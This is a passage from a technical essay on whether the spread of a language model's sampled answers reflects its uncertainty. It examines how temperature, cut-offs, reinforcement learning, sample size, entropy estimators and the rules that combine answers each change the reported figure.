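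Truncation raises the same problem. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Both methods then draw from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With p = 0.85 in the running example, A and B together reach 0.9, so C drops out, A's share rises to 0.67 and the entropy falls to 0.64. With p = 0.5, only A remains, so every draw is A and the entropy is zero. Keeling and Street point out that a p close to 0 almost guarantees consistent answers from any model, so the consistency may reflect the sampling method more than the model's credences.

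Cut-offs also make the reported entropy sensitive to small changes in probability. Suppose p is 0.6. If A has a probability of 0.601, it reaches the threshold alone, so every draw is A and the model appears certain. If A has 0.599, B is kept too, and A gets about two thirds of the draws. A difference of 0.002 in the probability the network gave A therefore changes the reported entropy by about 0.64 nats.

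A cut-off is especially likely to distort the share of an answer that the model can word in many ways. Suppose answer A has a total probability of 0.6, split evenly over three first tokens, while answer B has 0.4 on a single first token. With p = 0.5, the sampler keeps B's token and only one of A's, so A's share drops from 0.6 to one third. B is now sampled more often than A, only because A has more wordings.

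A measurement can depend on an outside setting and still be usable. The brightness of a star in a photograph depends on the exposure time the astronomer picks, but astronomers can still measure stars from photographs because they know the exposure and can correct for it. A researcher who knows the temperature can do much the same with one-token answers. If the shares are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, she can take their square roots and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives the shares at T = 1: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. She cannot undo a cut-off this way, because the answers it removed do not appear in the draws, but she can usually switch it off.

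The astronomer, however, knows she is correcting towards the star's own brightness. Converting shares from T = 0.5 to T = 1 is a correction only if the T = 1 figure is the model's own, and the arithmetic doesn't establish that it is. Keeling and Street's argument stands until someone gives a reason to prefer one temperature.

### The training temperature

Keeling and Street offer such a reason themselves. They suggest that the natural candidate is the temperature at which the developer trained the model, typically T = 1. At that setting, the output probabilities are the estimates the network reached through a long process of prediction and correction, and any other setting alters them.

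The reason is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each token of the training text, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that token. Suppose A follows a passage in 60 percent of cases, B in 30 percent and C in 10 percent. A network that outputs exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.90 nats. The sharper probabilities in the T = 0.5 row of the table would give 1.02, and the flatter ones in the T = 2 row would give 0.94. The true frequencies give the lowest possible average loss, so training pushes the T = 1 output towards them.

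Using T = 1 is only a convention. If the developer had computed the loss at T = 2, training would have favoured logits twice as large, and the output would have matched the text at T = 2. The reason for preferring T = 1 therefore holds for a particular network only to the extent that it was trained at that temperature.

Keeling and Street propose setting the top-p cut-off to p = 1, which removes no tokens and draws each one with exactly the probability the network gave it. One objection is that the network's estimates for very unlikely tokens are rough. If one sampled token in a thousand is junk, a thousand-token response has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, which can cause errors in the reasoning that follows. Users therefore have a good practical reason to exclude such tokens, but a researcher who does so replaces part of the network's output with her own judgement about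 which estimates to trust.

Keeling and Street think that these settings remove a distortion but give no positive reason to believe that the undistorted shares track credences. They advise caution until someone supplies such a reason.

### Tempering tokens and tempering responses

A second argument for T = 1 starts from the fact that "lower the temperature" has more than one meaning when answers have several tokens. Ordinary software applies the temperature to each next-token distribution in turn. One could instead apply it to the distribution over whole responses, by raising each complete response's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

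Suppose the first token of a response is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the response can continue in two equally likely ways that mean the same thing, and after B in only one. Two complete responses, each with probability 0.3, then give answer A, and one with probability 0.4 gives answer B. At T = 1, answer A has a total probability of 0.6.

Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are renormalized. Applied token by token, this makes the first step 0.36 against 0.16, which raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.69. The two continuations after A stay equally likely, so A's total remains 0.69. Applied to whole responses, halving the temperature gives squares of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which lowers A's share to 0.18 out of 0.34, or 0.53.

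| Temperature | A's share, token by token | A's share, whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the first method always gives A, and the second always gives B because the single most likely response has B as its answer.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two operations are the same, and they prove that they differ. Write α for 1/T. When the sampler chooses the next token, the weight of a candidate x depends on the probabilities p(s) of all the complete responses s that begin with the text so far followed by x:

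whole responses: weight of x = Σ p(s)^α

token by token: weight of x = (Σ p(s))^α

Whole-response tempering raises each response's probability to the power α and then adds the results, while token-level tempering adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power α. For A in the example, with α = 2, the weights are 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 and (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36 respectively. Whole-response tempering favours tokens that lead to a few very likely responses, and token-level tempering favours tokens that lead to many moderately likely ones. The two weights are always equal when α = 1. At other values they generally differ, though they can agree, as they do for one-token answers.

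*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the example of a model that has to choose an action. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 each to "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and 0.1 to irrelevant replies. A user lowers the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant replies. Because two of the actions start with "tap", the first token is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token widens this gap, so each tapping action ends up with a probability of 0.39 and "close door" with only 0.20. Anyone who counted the sampled answers would conclude that the model preferred tapping, although it originally gave the three actions equal probability.

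The effect of temperature also depends on where the wordings diverge. In the A/B example, the two responses that give answer A share their first token. If they began with different tokens, like "Paris" and "It's Paris", the first step would have three options, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Halving the temperature token by token would then give A a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.69, even though the responses, their meanings and their original probabilities would be the same. A degree of belief about the world should not depend on whether two paraphrases diverge at the first word or the second. At T = 1, answer A has a probability of 0.6 in both versions.

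Raising the token-level temperature can lower the entropy of the whole response. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which this happens. The effect is small in their example, but it is easy to construct one where it is larger. Suppose someone asks who wrote an anonymous letter. With probability 0.4 the model replies that nobody knows, and with probability 0.6 it starts to name someone, after which a hundred names are equally likely. The entropy over answers is 3.44 nats at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 makes the model more likely to name someone, which raises the entropy to 3.81 nats. Raising it to T = 2 makes the model less likely to name someone, and the entropy falls to 3.22 nats. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real models behave like this.

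Ordinary software does not temper whole responses exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible response, but researchers have found ways to avoid the sum. Shih and colleagues train a model further so that its ordinary draws approximate the tempered whole-response distribution. On a multiple-choice analogy task, this improved the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, by 10 percent over token-level tempering. Karan and Du use a sampler that works without further training. It takes a draft response, regenerates everything after a random position, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours responses with a high p^α. With enough repetitions, the results follow the tempered whole-response distribution.

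*Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by building responses one token at a time, and *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests exponents as high as 16. Both kinds of tempering are therefore now in use, so when a team reports that it "sharpened" a model's distribution, readers can't tell from that alone which figure the team measured.

The example adds less to the case for T = 1 than it first seems to. Tempering by tokens and tempering by responses agree at T = 1 because both leave the distribution unchanged there, and the same would be true of any other starting point. If someone took the T = 0.5 distribution to be the model's real one, the two operations would agree there too, as long as she changed nothing. So the agreement can't show which distribution to start from. Training has to settle that. Once it has, the example does show that moving away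 from the starting point takes two decisions, how far to go and whether to temper tokens or responses, and that no fact about the network settles the second.

### After reinforcement learning

The argument from training applies well to a model that has only been pretrained. Most models people use have also been through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, rather than to fit a distribution to text.

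The two kinds of training can favour different spreads of answers to the same question. Suppose that, on the evidence, A has a 0.6 chance of being right, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and that a grader gives one point for a right answer. A model that answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 points on average, while a model that always answers A earns 0.60. The grader therefore rewards having no spread, even though text prediction rewards a spread that matches the frequencies. Training may stop well before the model always answers A, but then the shares at T = 1 partly reflect how long training ran and how the grader awarded points.

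Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the pretrained model already had. Karan and Du cite findings that, after such training, models' reasoning is concentrated on text that was already likely under the pretrained model. With many attempts per problem, the pretrained model can even solve more problems than the trained one. *Power-SMC* describes the effect of reinforcement learning similarly. Karan and Du tested the idea by sampling from the whole-response power distribution of models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training. Single attempts came close to the accuracy of reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and surpassed it on programming problems.

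If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the pretrained model's distribution, then sampling the trained model at T = 1 resembles sampling the pretrained model at a low whole-response temperature. An exponent of 4 would turn shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent into 94, 6 and less than 0.1 percent. The trained model would look far more certain even though it had learned nothing new about the question.

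But reinforcement learning does something besides raising probabilities to a power, because the models trained with it lost their variety over repeated attempts while Karan and Du's sampler kept its variety. Karan and Du also ran their tests on reasoning tasks, which may be a poor guide to how a model spreads its answers over facts about cancer drugs.

The phrase "the temperature used in training" is also ambiguous. During reinforcement learning, a developer samples the practice responses at some temperature, possibly with a cut-off, and that temperature need not be 1. If she picks 0.7, the grader's scores shape how the model behaves at 0.7. The model then has two training temperatures, one from text prediction and one from reinforcement learning, and Keeling and Street do not say in their reply which has priority.

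T = 1 without cut-offs is a sensible standard for reporting, because the final network's weights fix that distribution exactly, however they were trained, and other people can reproduce it. But the weights fix the T = 0.7 distribution just as exactly. T = 1 was special because the network had learned to match a distribution at that setting. This is only partly true after reinforcement learning, so the case for T = 1 is good for models that have only been pretrained and weak for the rest.

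### The temperatures researchers use

The choice of temperature varies even within one line of work. In 2023, Kuhn and two colleagues computed semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5, which they chose partly by using questions with known answers. All three also worked on the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, which used 1.0. In the running example, that change alone would raise the entropy from 0.59 to 0.90.

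Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, measured how well several uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones at four temperatures. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is old by now. Their own score, also called Inv-Entropy, uses ten versions of each question, the original and nine paraphrases, and draws several answers to each. It then estimates how varied the questions are that could have led to a given answer. These are the AUROC figures on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

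| Score | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
| Similarity of wording among answers | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.578 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.827 | 0.810 |

Semantic entropy was little better than chance at a temperature of 0.3 and kept improving up to 1.4. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its score rose even more, from 0.548 to 0.773. Each figure has a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, so the differences between neighbouring temperatures mean little, but the overall rise is probably real.

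The likely cause is that the draws agree on most questions at low temperatures, so most questions score zero and cannot be ranked against each other. Five draws from the running example would all give the same answer 62 percent of the time at T = 0.3, but only 8 percent at T = 1. Song and colleagues observe that semantic entropy tends to cluster at a few values. The temperature may also have changed how often the model was right, which would also affect the AUROC.

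A comparison between methods can thus depend heavily on the temperature. On TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy leads semantic entropy by 0.29 at T = 0.3 but by only 0.08 at T = 1.4. The paper's main comparison gives semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.579 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on SciQ, its figures for T = 0.3 and T = 0.7 respectively. Taken alone, that comparison makes semantic entropy look like a much worse detector than it is at the temperature Farquhar and colleagues used.

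How well a score predicts errors at each setting does not reveal the model's own temperature. Of the four temperatures tested, semantic entropy predicts errors best at 1.4 on both TriviaQA and SciQ, while Inv-Entropy predicts them best at 0.3 on TriviaQA and 0.7 on SciQ. A single network cannot have a different true temperature for each formula applied to it. A researcher who wants an error detector can reasonably use whichever setting works best, but its success does not make the resulting score the model's credence.

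Song and colleagues also propose a way to judge uncertainty scores without knowing the right answers. They count a score as better if it rises with every increase in temperature on a larger proportion of questions. Across all four temperatures, Inv-Entropy rose at every step on 19 percent of TriviaQA questions, and semantic entropy did so on 4 percent. This is a reasonable check on how well a score detects small changes in the spread of the output, except that whole-response entropy can fall as the temperature rises.

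This measure rewards the wrong behavior if it is used to check whether a score reflects the model's own uncertainty. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights or the question, so it shouldn't change any credence that the weights encode. A score that tracked this credence perfectly would therefore stay the same, and it would get zero on this measure.

### Models without a temperature setting

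Users of some of the strongest current models can no longer choose the temperature and token cut-offs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests, and some values of these settings cause the request to fail with an error.

Anthropic restricted these settings in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it let users set the temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists all three settings as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onward and ignores them. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for calling different models, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only the default temperature and top-p.

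Keeling and Street objected that the user picks the temperature, but here the user does not. This makes it easier to treat the spread as the uncertainty of the whole deployed system, because the sampling settings are now a fixed part of the product, like its weights, and two researchers who question it are less likely to have configured it differently. But it makes the uncertainty of the network inside harder to infer, because somebody at the company still chose the settings, and an outsider who doesn't know them can't correct for them. A 70–30 split between G12C and G12D could mean that the network gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the system samples at T = 1. It could equally mean that the probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4 and the system samples at T = 0.5.

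Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, would remove much of this doubt. Kumaran and colleagues could use the probabilities behind GPT-4o's answers, so they didn't need to infer them from counts. A researcher who has the T = 1 probabilities can also correct for sampling at another temperature by weighting each response by its probability at T = 1 divided by the probability with which the sampler drew it. In the A/B example at T = 0.5, each A would count for 0.6/0.69 and each B for 0.4/0.31, which brings the shares back to 60 and 40 percent. The method can be applied to long responses but becomes unreliable, because a few draws can carry nearly all the weight. It also cannot recover responses that a cut-off made impossible. A researcher with neither log-probabilities nor a known temperature has only the counts.

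An effort setting has meanwhile taken the place of temperature. Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to reason before it answers. Users cannot turn this reasoning off, but they can choose among five levels of effort, which control how deeply the model thinks. Effort can change how often each answer appears, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Anthropic sets the default to high for Claude Fable 5.2 and to medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who compares the spread of the two models' answers at the default settings is comparing them at different levels of effort.

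## Choosing the number of samples and the rule that combines them

Suppose the researcher has settled on a temperature of 1 with no cut-offs. She still has to choose how many answers about sotorasib to draw and how to combine them into one figure. The combining rule, such as taking the share of the most common answer or computing an entropy, determines which quantity she is estimating. Drawing more answers brings her estimate closer to the value of that quantity, which the weights, the prompt and the settings already determine.

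### Sampling error

In the running example, A has probability 0.6. Its share of n independent draws has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is roughly how far the share tends to fall from 0.6. The standard error is 0.155 for ten draws and 0.049 for a hundred, so ten draws give only a rough estimate of the probability. The researcher's seven out of ten would be an ordinary result whether the model's probability for G12C were 0.55 or 0.85.

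These errors cancel out over many sets of draws, because the share of A is 0.6 on average, but the estimated entropy is too low on average. Statisticians call it the plug-in estimate, because it plugs the observed shares into the formula in place of the probabilities. A single draw always has an entropy of zero. Two draws from the running example agree 46 percent of the time, which gives zero, and otherwise give ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the average is 0.37. With ten draws the average is 0.78, still about 0.1 below the true 0.90, and with a hundred the gap shrinks to about 0.01. The estimate is low partly because small samples miss rare answers (C is absent from 35 percent of sets of ten). Also, entropy falls more when a set is too lopsided than it rises when a set is too even by the same amount.

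The shortfall grows with the number of possible answers. An entropy estimated from ten draws can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even for a question with a hundred equally likely answers and a true entropy of 4.61. Using the same number of draws for every question therefore doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate is exact for a question that always gets the same answer but may be only half the true entropy for a question with many answers.

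In studies of generated code, measured entropy can rise substantially with the number of samples. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, had GPT-4o write programs for 175 competition problems at a temperature of 1 and grouped the programs that behaved identically. The entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 programs per problem to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a similar rise for formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Over 161 tasks, the average entropy was 1.436 bits with 5 samples, 2.839 with 30 and 3.168 with 50 (a bit is 0.69 nats), and it was still rising. Both teams chose 30 as a compromise between precision and the resources needed for more samples. The models did not become less certain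 between the fifth sample and the thirtieth, but a reader comparing a study that used 5 samples with one that used 30 could easily mistake the difference in sample size for a difference in uncertainty.

In a system that returns the majority answer, the number of samples changes what the system outputs. Raising it from one to three makes the system return the model's most likely answer more often. When a researcher draws ten samples to measure how often the model gives each answer, the number affects only how accurate the measurement is.

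### Estimating what the draws missed

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest from a few traps. Their corrections use the number of species caught exactly once, because if there are many of these, the traps probably missed other species entirely. For sampled answers, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen answers is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If ten draws give one answer seven times, another twice and a third once, the estimate is 0.1.

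A standard correction, the Chao–Shen estimator, first shrinks each observed share by the estimated unseen probability, turning 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each answer's term in the entropy formula by the chance that ten draws would include that answer, which gives extra weight to the rare answers that appeared to make up for those that did not. For the seven, two and one split, this raises the entropy estimate from 0.80 to 1.00. The true value is 0.90, so here the correction overshoots by as much as the plug-in estimate fell short. If C had never appeared and the draws had split seven and three, no answer would have appeared exactly once, and the correction would only have raised the estimate from 0.61 to 0.62. The correction reduces the error on average, but it can't detect a missing rare answer when the sample contains no sign of one.

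McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested such corrections on five instruction-tuned models and four sets of questions. Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, so they used an estimate from 100 draws instead. Estimates from ten draws were too low on average. Their own estimator combines the Good–Turing idea with a second estimate of the number of possible answers, based on how strongly the responses imply one another. It had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 for the plug-in estimate to 1.06 for Chao–Shen and 0.80 for the new estimator. There was less to correct where the answers varied little. For Gemma 3 12B on one set of general questions, the error fell from 0.09 to 0.06. The corrected figure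 was far too high for three questions on which a very rare answer appeared in the first ten draws.

In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) estimate m, the total probability of the answers missing from a sample. They work out how much probability a sample of that size should miss if m were correct, and choose the m that matches the result. They tested the method on samples of ten from 72 distributions they had built themselves, so they could compare its estimates with the true values. It did particularly well when there were more possible answers than draws. They also found that, in this situation, the estimators with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample. No entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution, so a researcher has to accept some bias or some variance.

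Token probabilities make the problem easier. Suppose two draws from the earlier Paris example produce one "Paris", with probability 0.5, and one "It's Paris", with probability 0.4. The researcher could count the answers and learn only that both draws agree, but if she adds their probabilities, she knows that this answer has a probability of at least 0.9. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses such lower bounds in a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) treats the leftover probability, here 0.1, as a sign of uncertainty. It warns that the calculation has to include the token that ends the response, because otherwise a probability of 0.8 for "vatican" also covers responses that continue to "vatican city".

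These corrections use the draws, the token probabilities and general facts about sampling, but no answer key. With enough draws, they converge to the same value as the plug-in estimate. So if the uncorrected entropy counts as the model's own uncertainty, the corrected entropy does too, and it is usually closer to the value both are meant to estimate.

### Other routes to the same number

A researcher with access to token probabilities doesn't have to sample. Beam search builds several responses one token at a time, keeping only the most likely partial responses at each step. It is deterministic and never returns the same string twice. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, use it to estimate how far the model's possible responses differ in meaning from the answer it gave. If responses either match that answer or don't, this is the probability that a newly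 sampled response would disagree with it. The usual method samples M responses and counts the disagreements, while theirs finds M responses by beam search and weights each by its probability divided by the total probability of all M.

In one illustration, the question is who sang "Thriller". Two of five draws give Michael Jackson, for a confidence of 0.4, while beam search finds two forms of his name with a combined probability of 0.58. In another, the question is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. All five draws give Canberra, which looks like certainty. Beam search gives Canberra 0.90 but also finds the right answer, Melbourne.

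Beam search replaces random error with a fixed error, because it ignores every response outside the beams. Let m be the total probability of the beams and d the difference between the average disagreement inside and outside them. The beam estimate is then off by (1 − m) × d, while the typical error of M random draws is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the disagreement. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that ten beams always give a more accurate estimate than ten draws typically do when the beams hold more than 84.2 percent of the probability, as they did for 22.7 percent of the trivia questions tested with Gemma 3 4B. But the derivation uses the largest value that σ could have, so beams can do worse above that threshold when σ is smaller. For example, if the beams hold 85 percent of the probability, all on the answer the model gave, and every other response disagrees with it, the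 beam estimate is off by 0.15, while ten draws are typically off by about 0.11. A better argument for beams is that Fadeeva and colleagues found they predicted answer quality better than random draws did on short-answer questions.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, still sample at random but steer the model away from repeating itself. As the model writes each response, their sampler lowers the score of any token that would bring the text closer in meaning to an earlier response. This distorts each answer's share of the samples, so they weight each response by its original probability divided by its probability under steering, the same correction that can undo a known temperature. Suppose steering changed the running example's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each A would then count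 for 1.5, each B for 0.75 and each C for 0.5. Ten draws that split four, four and two would have weighted totals of 6, 3 and 1, which match the original proportions. The chance of missing C altogether would fall from 35 to 11 percent. As with the temperature correction, a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the estimate.

Random draws, beams and steered draws all lead to the same number, given enough of them. This follows from algebra, because each method approximates the same sum over responses using probabilities from the same network. If they failed to converge, the likely explanation would be a programming error. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the number exists apart from any procedure. Agreement between a surveyor and a satellite on a mountain's height is more informative, because their measurements could have differed.

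The comparison settles one point in the dispute over whether sampling reveals a quantity or helps create it. Beam search uses no noise, so the quantity cannot be a by-product of noise. But the beams' probabilities still depend on the temperature, and halving it would shift the estimates from all three methods to a new common value. A quantity can also have a definite value without being a degree of belief. For example, the probability that a response has an even number of letters doesn't depend on how it is estimated either, and no one thinks it measures what the model believes about sotorasib.

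### Ten answers, several confidences

Suppose ten answers split six, three and one. These are some of the ways to turn them into a confidence between 0 and 1:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 6/10 − 3/10 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise agreement | 18 of 45 pairs match | 0.40 |
| One minus entropy, as a fraction of the maximum for three answers | 1 − 0.90/ln 3 | 0.18 |
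| One minus entropy, as a fraction of the maximum for ten draws | 1 − 0.90/ln 10 | 0.61 |

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) calls the first rule the most common, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) gives formulas for the first three. Two researchers could both report one minus normalised entropy for the same ten answers and get 18 and 61 percent.

The first three rules are functions of the answer distribution. With unlimited draws from the running example, they would settle at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.46. The last figure is the probability that two new draws agree. Pairwise agreement in this set is only 0.40 because no draw is paired with itself. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) gives the formula, Σ f(f − 1) / N(N − 1), where f is the number of times each answer appears in N draws. Its average over many sets is exactly 0.46, so unlike entropy it needs no correction.

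Several of these quantities are Rényi entropies, a family in which a parameter called the order controls how much rare answers count. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such measures, describes their exponentials, which ecologists use as effective numbers of species. For the running example, the effective number of answers is 3 at order 0, where every answer counts equally; 2.45 at order 1, which is ordinary entropy; 2.17 at order 2, which is based on pairwise agreement; and 1.67 at infinite order, where only the top answer counts. Each order suits a different purpose. *Entropic Uncertainty Relations and their Applications* (2015) explains that the infinite order gives the best possible chance of guessing the outcome, and order 2 gives the chance that two independent outcomes match.

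The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between two questions, such as the running example and the two-answer question from the discussion of temperature, whose answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The model's uncertainty appears lower on the running example by top share (0.60 against 0.55) and lead (0.30 against 0.10), but higher by entropy (0.90 against 0.69) and pairwise agreement (0.46 against 0.51). Drawing more samples would only make this disagreement between the rules clearer.

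Researchers sometimes choose between these rules on practical grounds. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) predicts a smooth distribution over meanings, which avoids sampling when the model is in use, and measures the distribution's spread at order 2 because that order has an exact formula. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several alternatives to ordinary entropy and leaves the choice to depend on the problem. Both approaches are sensible, but they give no reason to think that one order is closer than another to the model's own uncertainty.

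In some rules the number of draws changes the confidence itself, as well as its error. With ln 10 as the normaliser, the six, three and one split gives 0.61, but a hundred draws in the same proportions give 0.80, because the normaliser is now ln 100. With ln 3, the result depends on whether C appeared. If the one C had been another B, the six and four split would have had only two distinct answers, so the normaliser would have been ln 2 and the confidence would have dropped from 0.18 to 0.03. The survey also lists a rule that defines confidence as 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of draws. Three distinct answers give 0.70 in ten draws and 0.97 in a hundred, so a researcher can raise the confidence almost as high as she likes by sampling more.

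The number of distinct answers has a similar problem. McCabe and colleagues found that two estimates of this number were among the best detectors of wrong answers they tested. But softmax gives every token some probability, so at T = 1 without cut-offs a model could eventually produce an enormous number of answers to any question. The useful quantity is the number of distinct answers in a small sample. In the running example, it averages 1.9 for three draws and 2.6 for ten. The number of draws is part of the definition, so anyone who uses this measure has to fix it first.

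Even "semantic entropy" refers to more than one calculation. The estimation formula Kuhn and colleagues printed averages −ln P(a) over the distinct answers found, weighting each equally. With the running example's exact probabilities, this gives 1.34 nats. Averaging over the ten draws instead, so that A counts six times, B three times and C once, gives the intended 0.90 nats. Kuhn and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but Park and Cho call the original way of computing each answer's probability biased, because it adds up the probabilities of only the wordings that were sampled.

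### Length normalisation

All the rules in the table work from how often each answer appears. Rules that use token probabilities often make an adjustment for length, because every additional token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below 1. A long response thus has a tiny probability even if the model was nearly sure of every word. The usual remedy takes the nth root of the probability of a response with n tokens:

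p̄(s | x) = p(s | x)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities makes responses of different lengths easier to compare. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) call it a heuristic and point out that the values don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they don't form a probability distribution.

Suppose the model gives answer A in one token with probability 0.6 and answer B in four tokens with probability 0.4. Adjusting for length leaves A at 0.6 but raises B to the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.80. After rescaling to sum to 1, A has 0.43 and B has 0.57. B now ranks first only because it takes more tokens to write, although the model would still answer A in six draws out of ten. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that the adjustment can overcorrect in this way, penalising short responses instead of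 long ones.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) acknowledges that length normalisation removes the clear meaning of one term in its score. The term normally gives the probability that two responses coincide, but after normalisation it no longer does, because the model does not draw responses with the adjusted probabilities. The score still detects errors about as well as before on short answers, and it does very well on long ones.

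Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that length normalisation can help considerably. Length-normalised semantic entropy ranked among the top three methods in 56 percent of their comparisons, against 12.5 percent for the unnormalised version. But answer length alone, which uses no probabilities, ranked in the top three in 31 percent. A long answer may itself be a warning sign, and a score can use it without measuring how the model divides its probability between answers.

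Other rules use a different kind of information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes scores that use only probabilities, scores that group responses by meaning, and hybrids that add an outside signal of relevance or consistency. One hybrid, SentenceSAR, treats a response as less uncertain when a separate language model rates the other responses as similar to it. An adjustable constant controls the size of this effect. The result therefore depends partly on the second model and on the value someone chose for the constant.

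### Seven definitions in one study

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) observe that there is no agreed way to define a distribution over meanings, so they use seven definitions, two from earlier work and five of their own. Each definition scores every group of same-meaning responses, then rescales the scores to add up to 1 over the groups that appeared, so an answer that was never sampled always gets zero.

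The table applies the definitions to the six, three and one split. "Likelihood" means the length-normalised probability of a response. In this example, each answer is one token long and the three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so length normalisation changes nothing. Repeated responses count each time they appear.

| Measure | Score before rescaling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
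| Empirical | number of responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood-based | sum of likelihoods | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Mean likelihood | average likelihood | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Internal consistency | sum of likelihoods × exp(−entropy of the likelihoods within the group) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian | share of responses × product of likelihoods | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Tempered Bayesian | Bayesian score to the power 1/α, here with α = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
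| Gibbs | share of responses × product of likelihoods to the power α, here with α = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The empirical measure is the only one that always estimates the answer distribution. The likelihood-based measure counts probability twice, because a likely response comes up more often and also gets a higher weight each time. The result is exactly the same as halving the temperature, for example from T = 1 to T = 0.5. Counting each distinct response once would avoid the problem in this example.

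The mean-likelihood measure gives the right figures here only because each answer has a single wording. If A's 0.6 were split evenly among three wordings and B's 0.4 stayed on one, A's mean likelihood would be 0.2 and its rescaled score one third. The internal-consistency measure is meant to give lower scores to groups whose responses differ in likelihood. Among groups with the same number of responses and the same total likelihood, it instead gives them higher scores, because entropy lowers the score and is highest when the likelihoods are equal. Two responses at 0.5 each score 0.50, while two at 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.72.

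The Bayesian measure treats the share of responses as a prior and the product of their likelihoods as evidence. Because likelihoods are below 1, each additional response in favour of an answer makes its product smaller, so C, with one response, scores higher than B, with three. If a hundred draws split 60, 30 and 10, C would get 99.7 percent. Likelihoods closer to 1 would slow this effect but not stop it, so more sampling can take the measure further from the answer distribution. The tempered and Gibbs versions each add a constant, α, that the researcher has to choose. Lowering α sharpens the tempered version but brings the Gibbs version closer to the plain shares.

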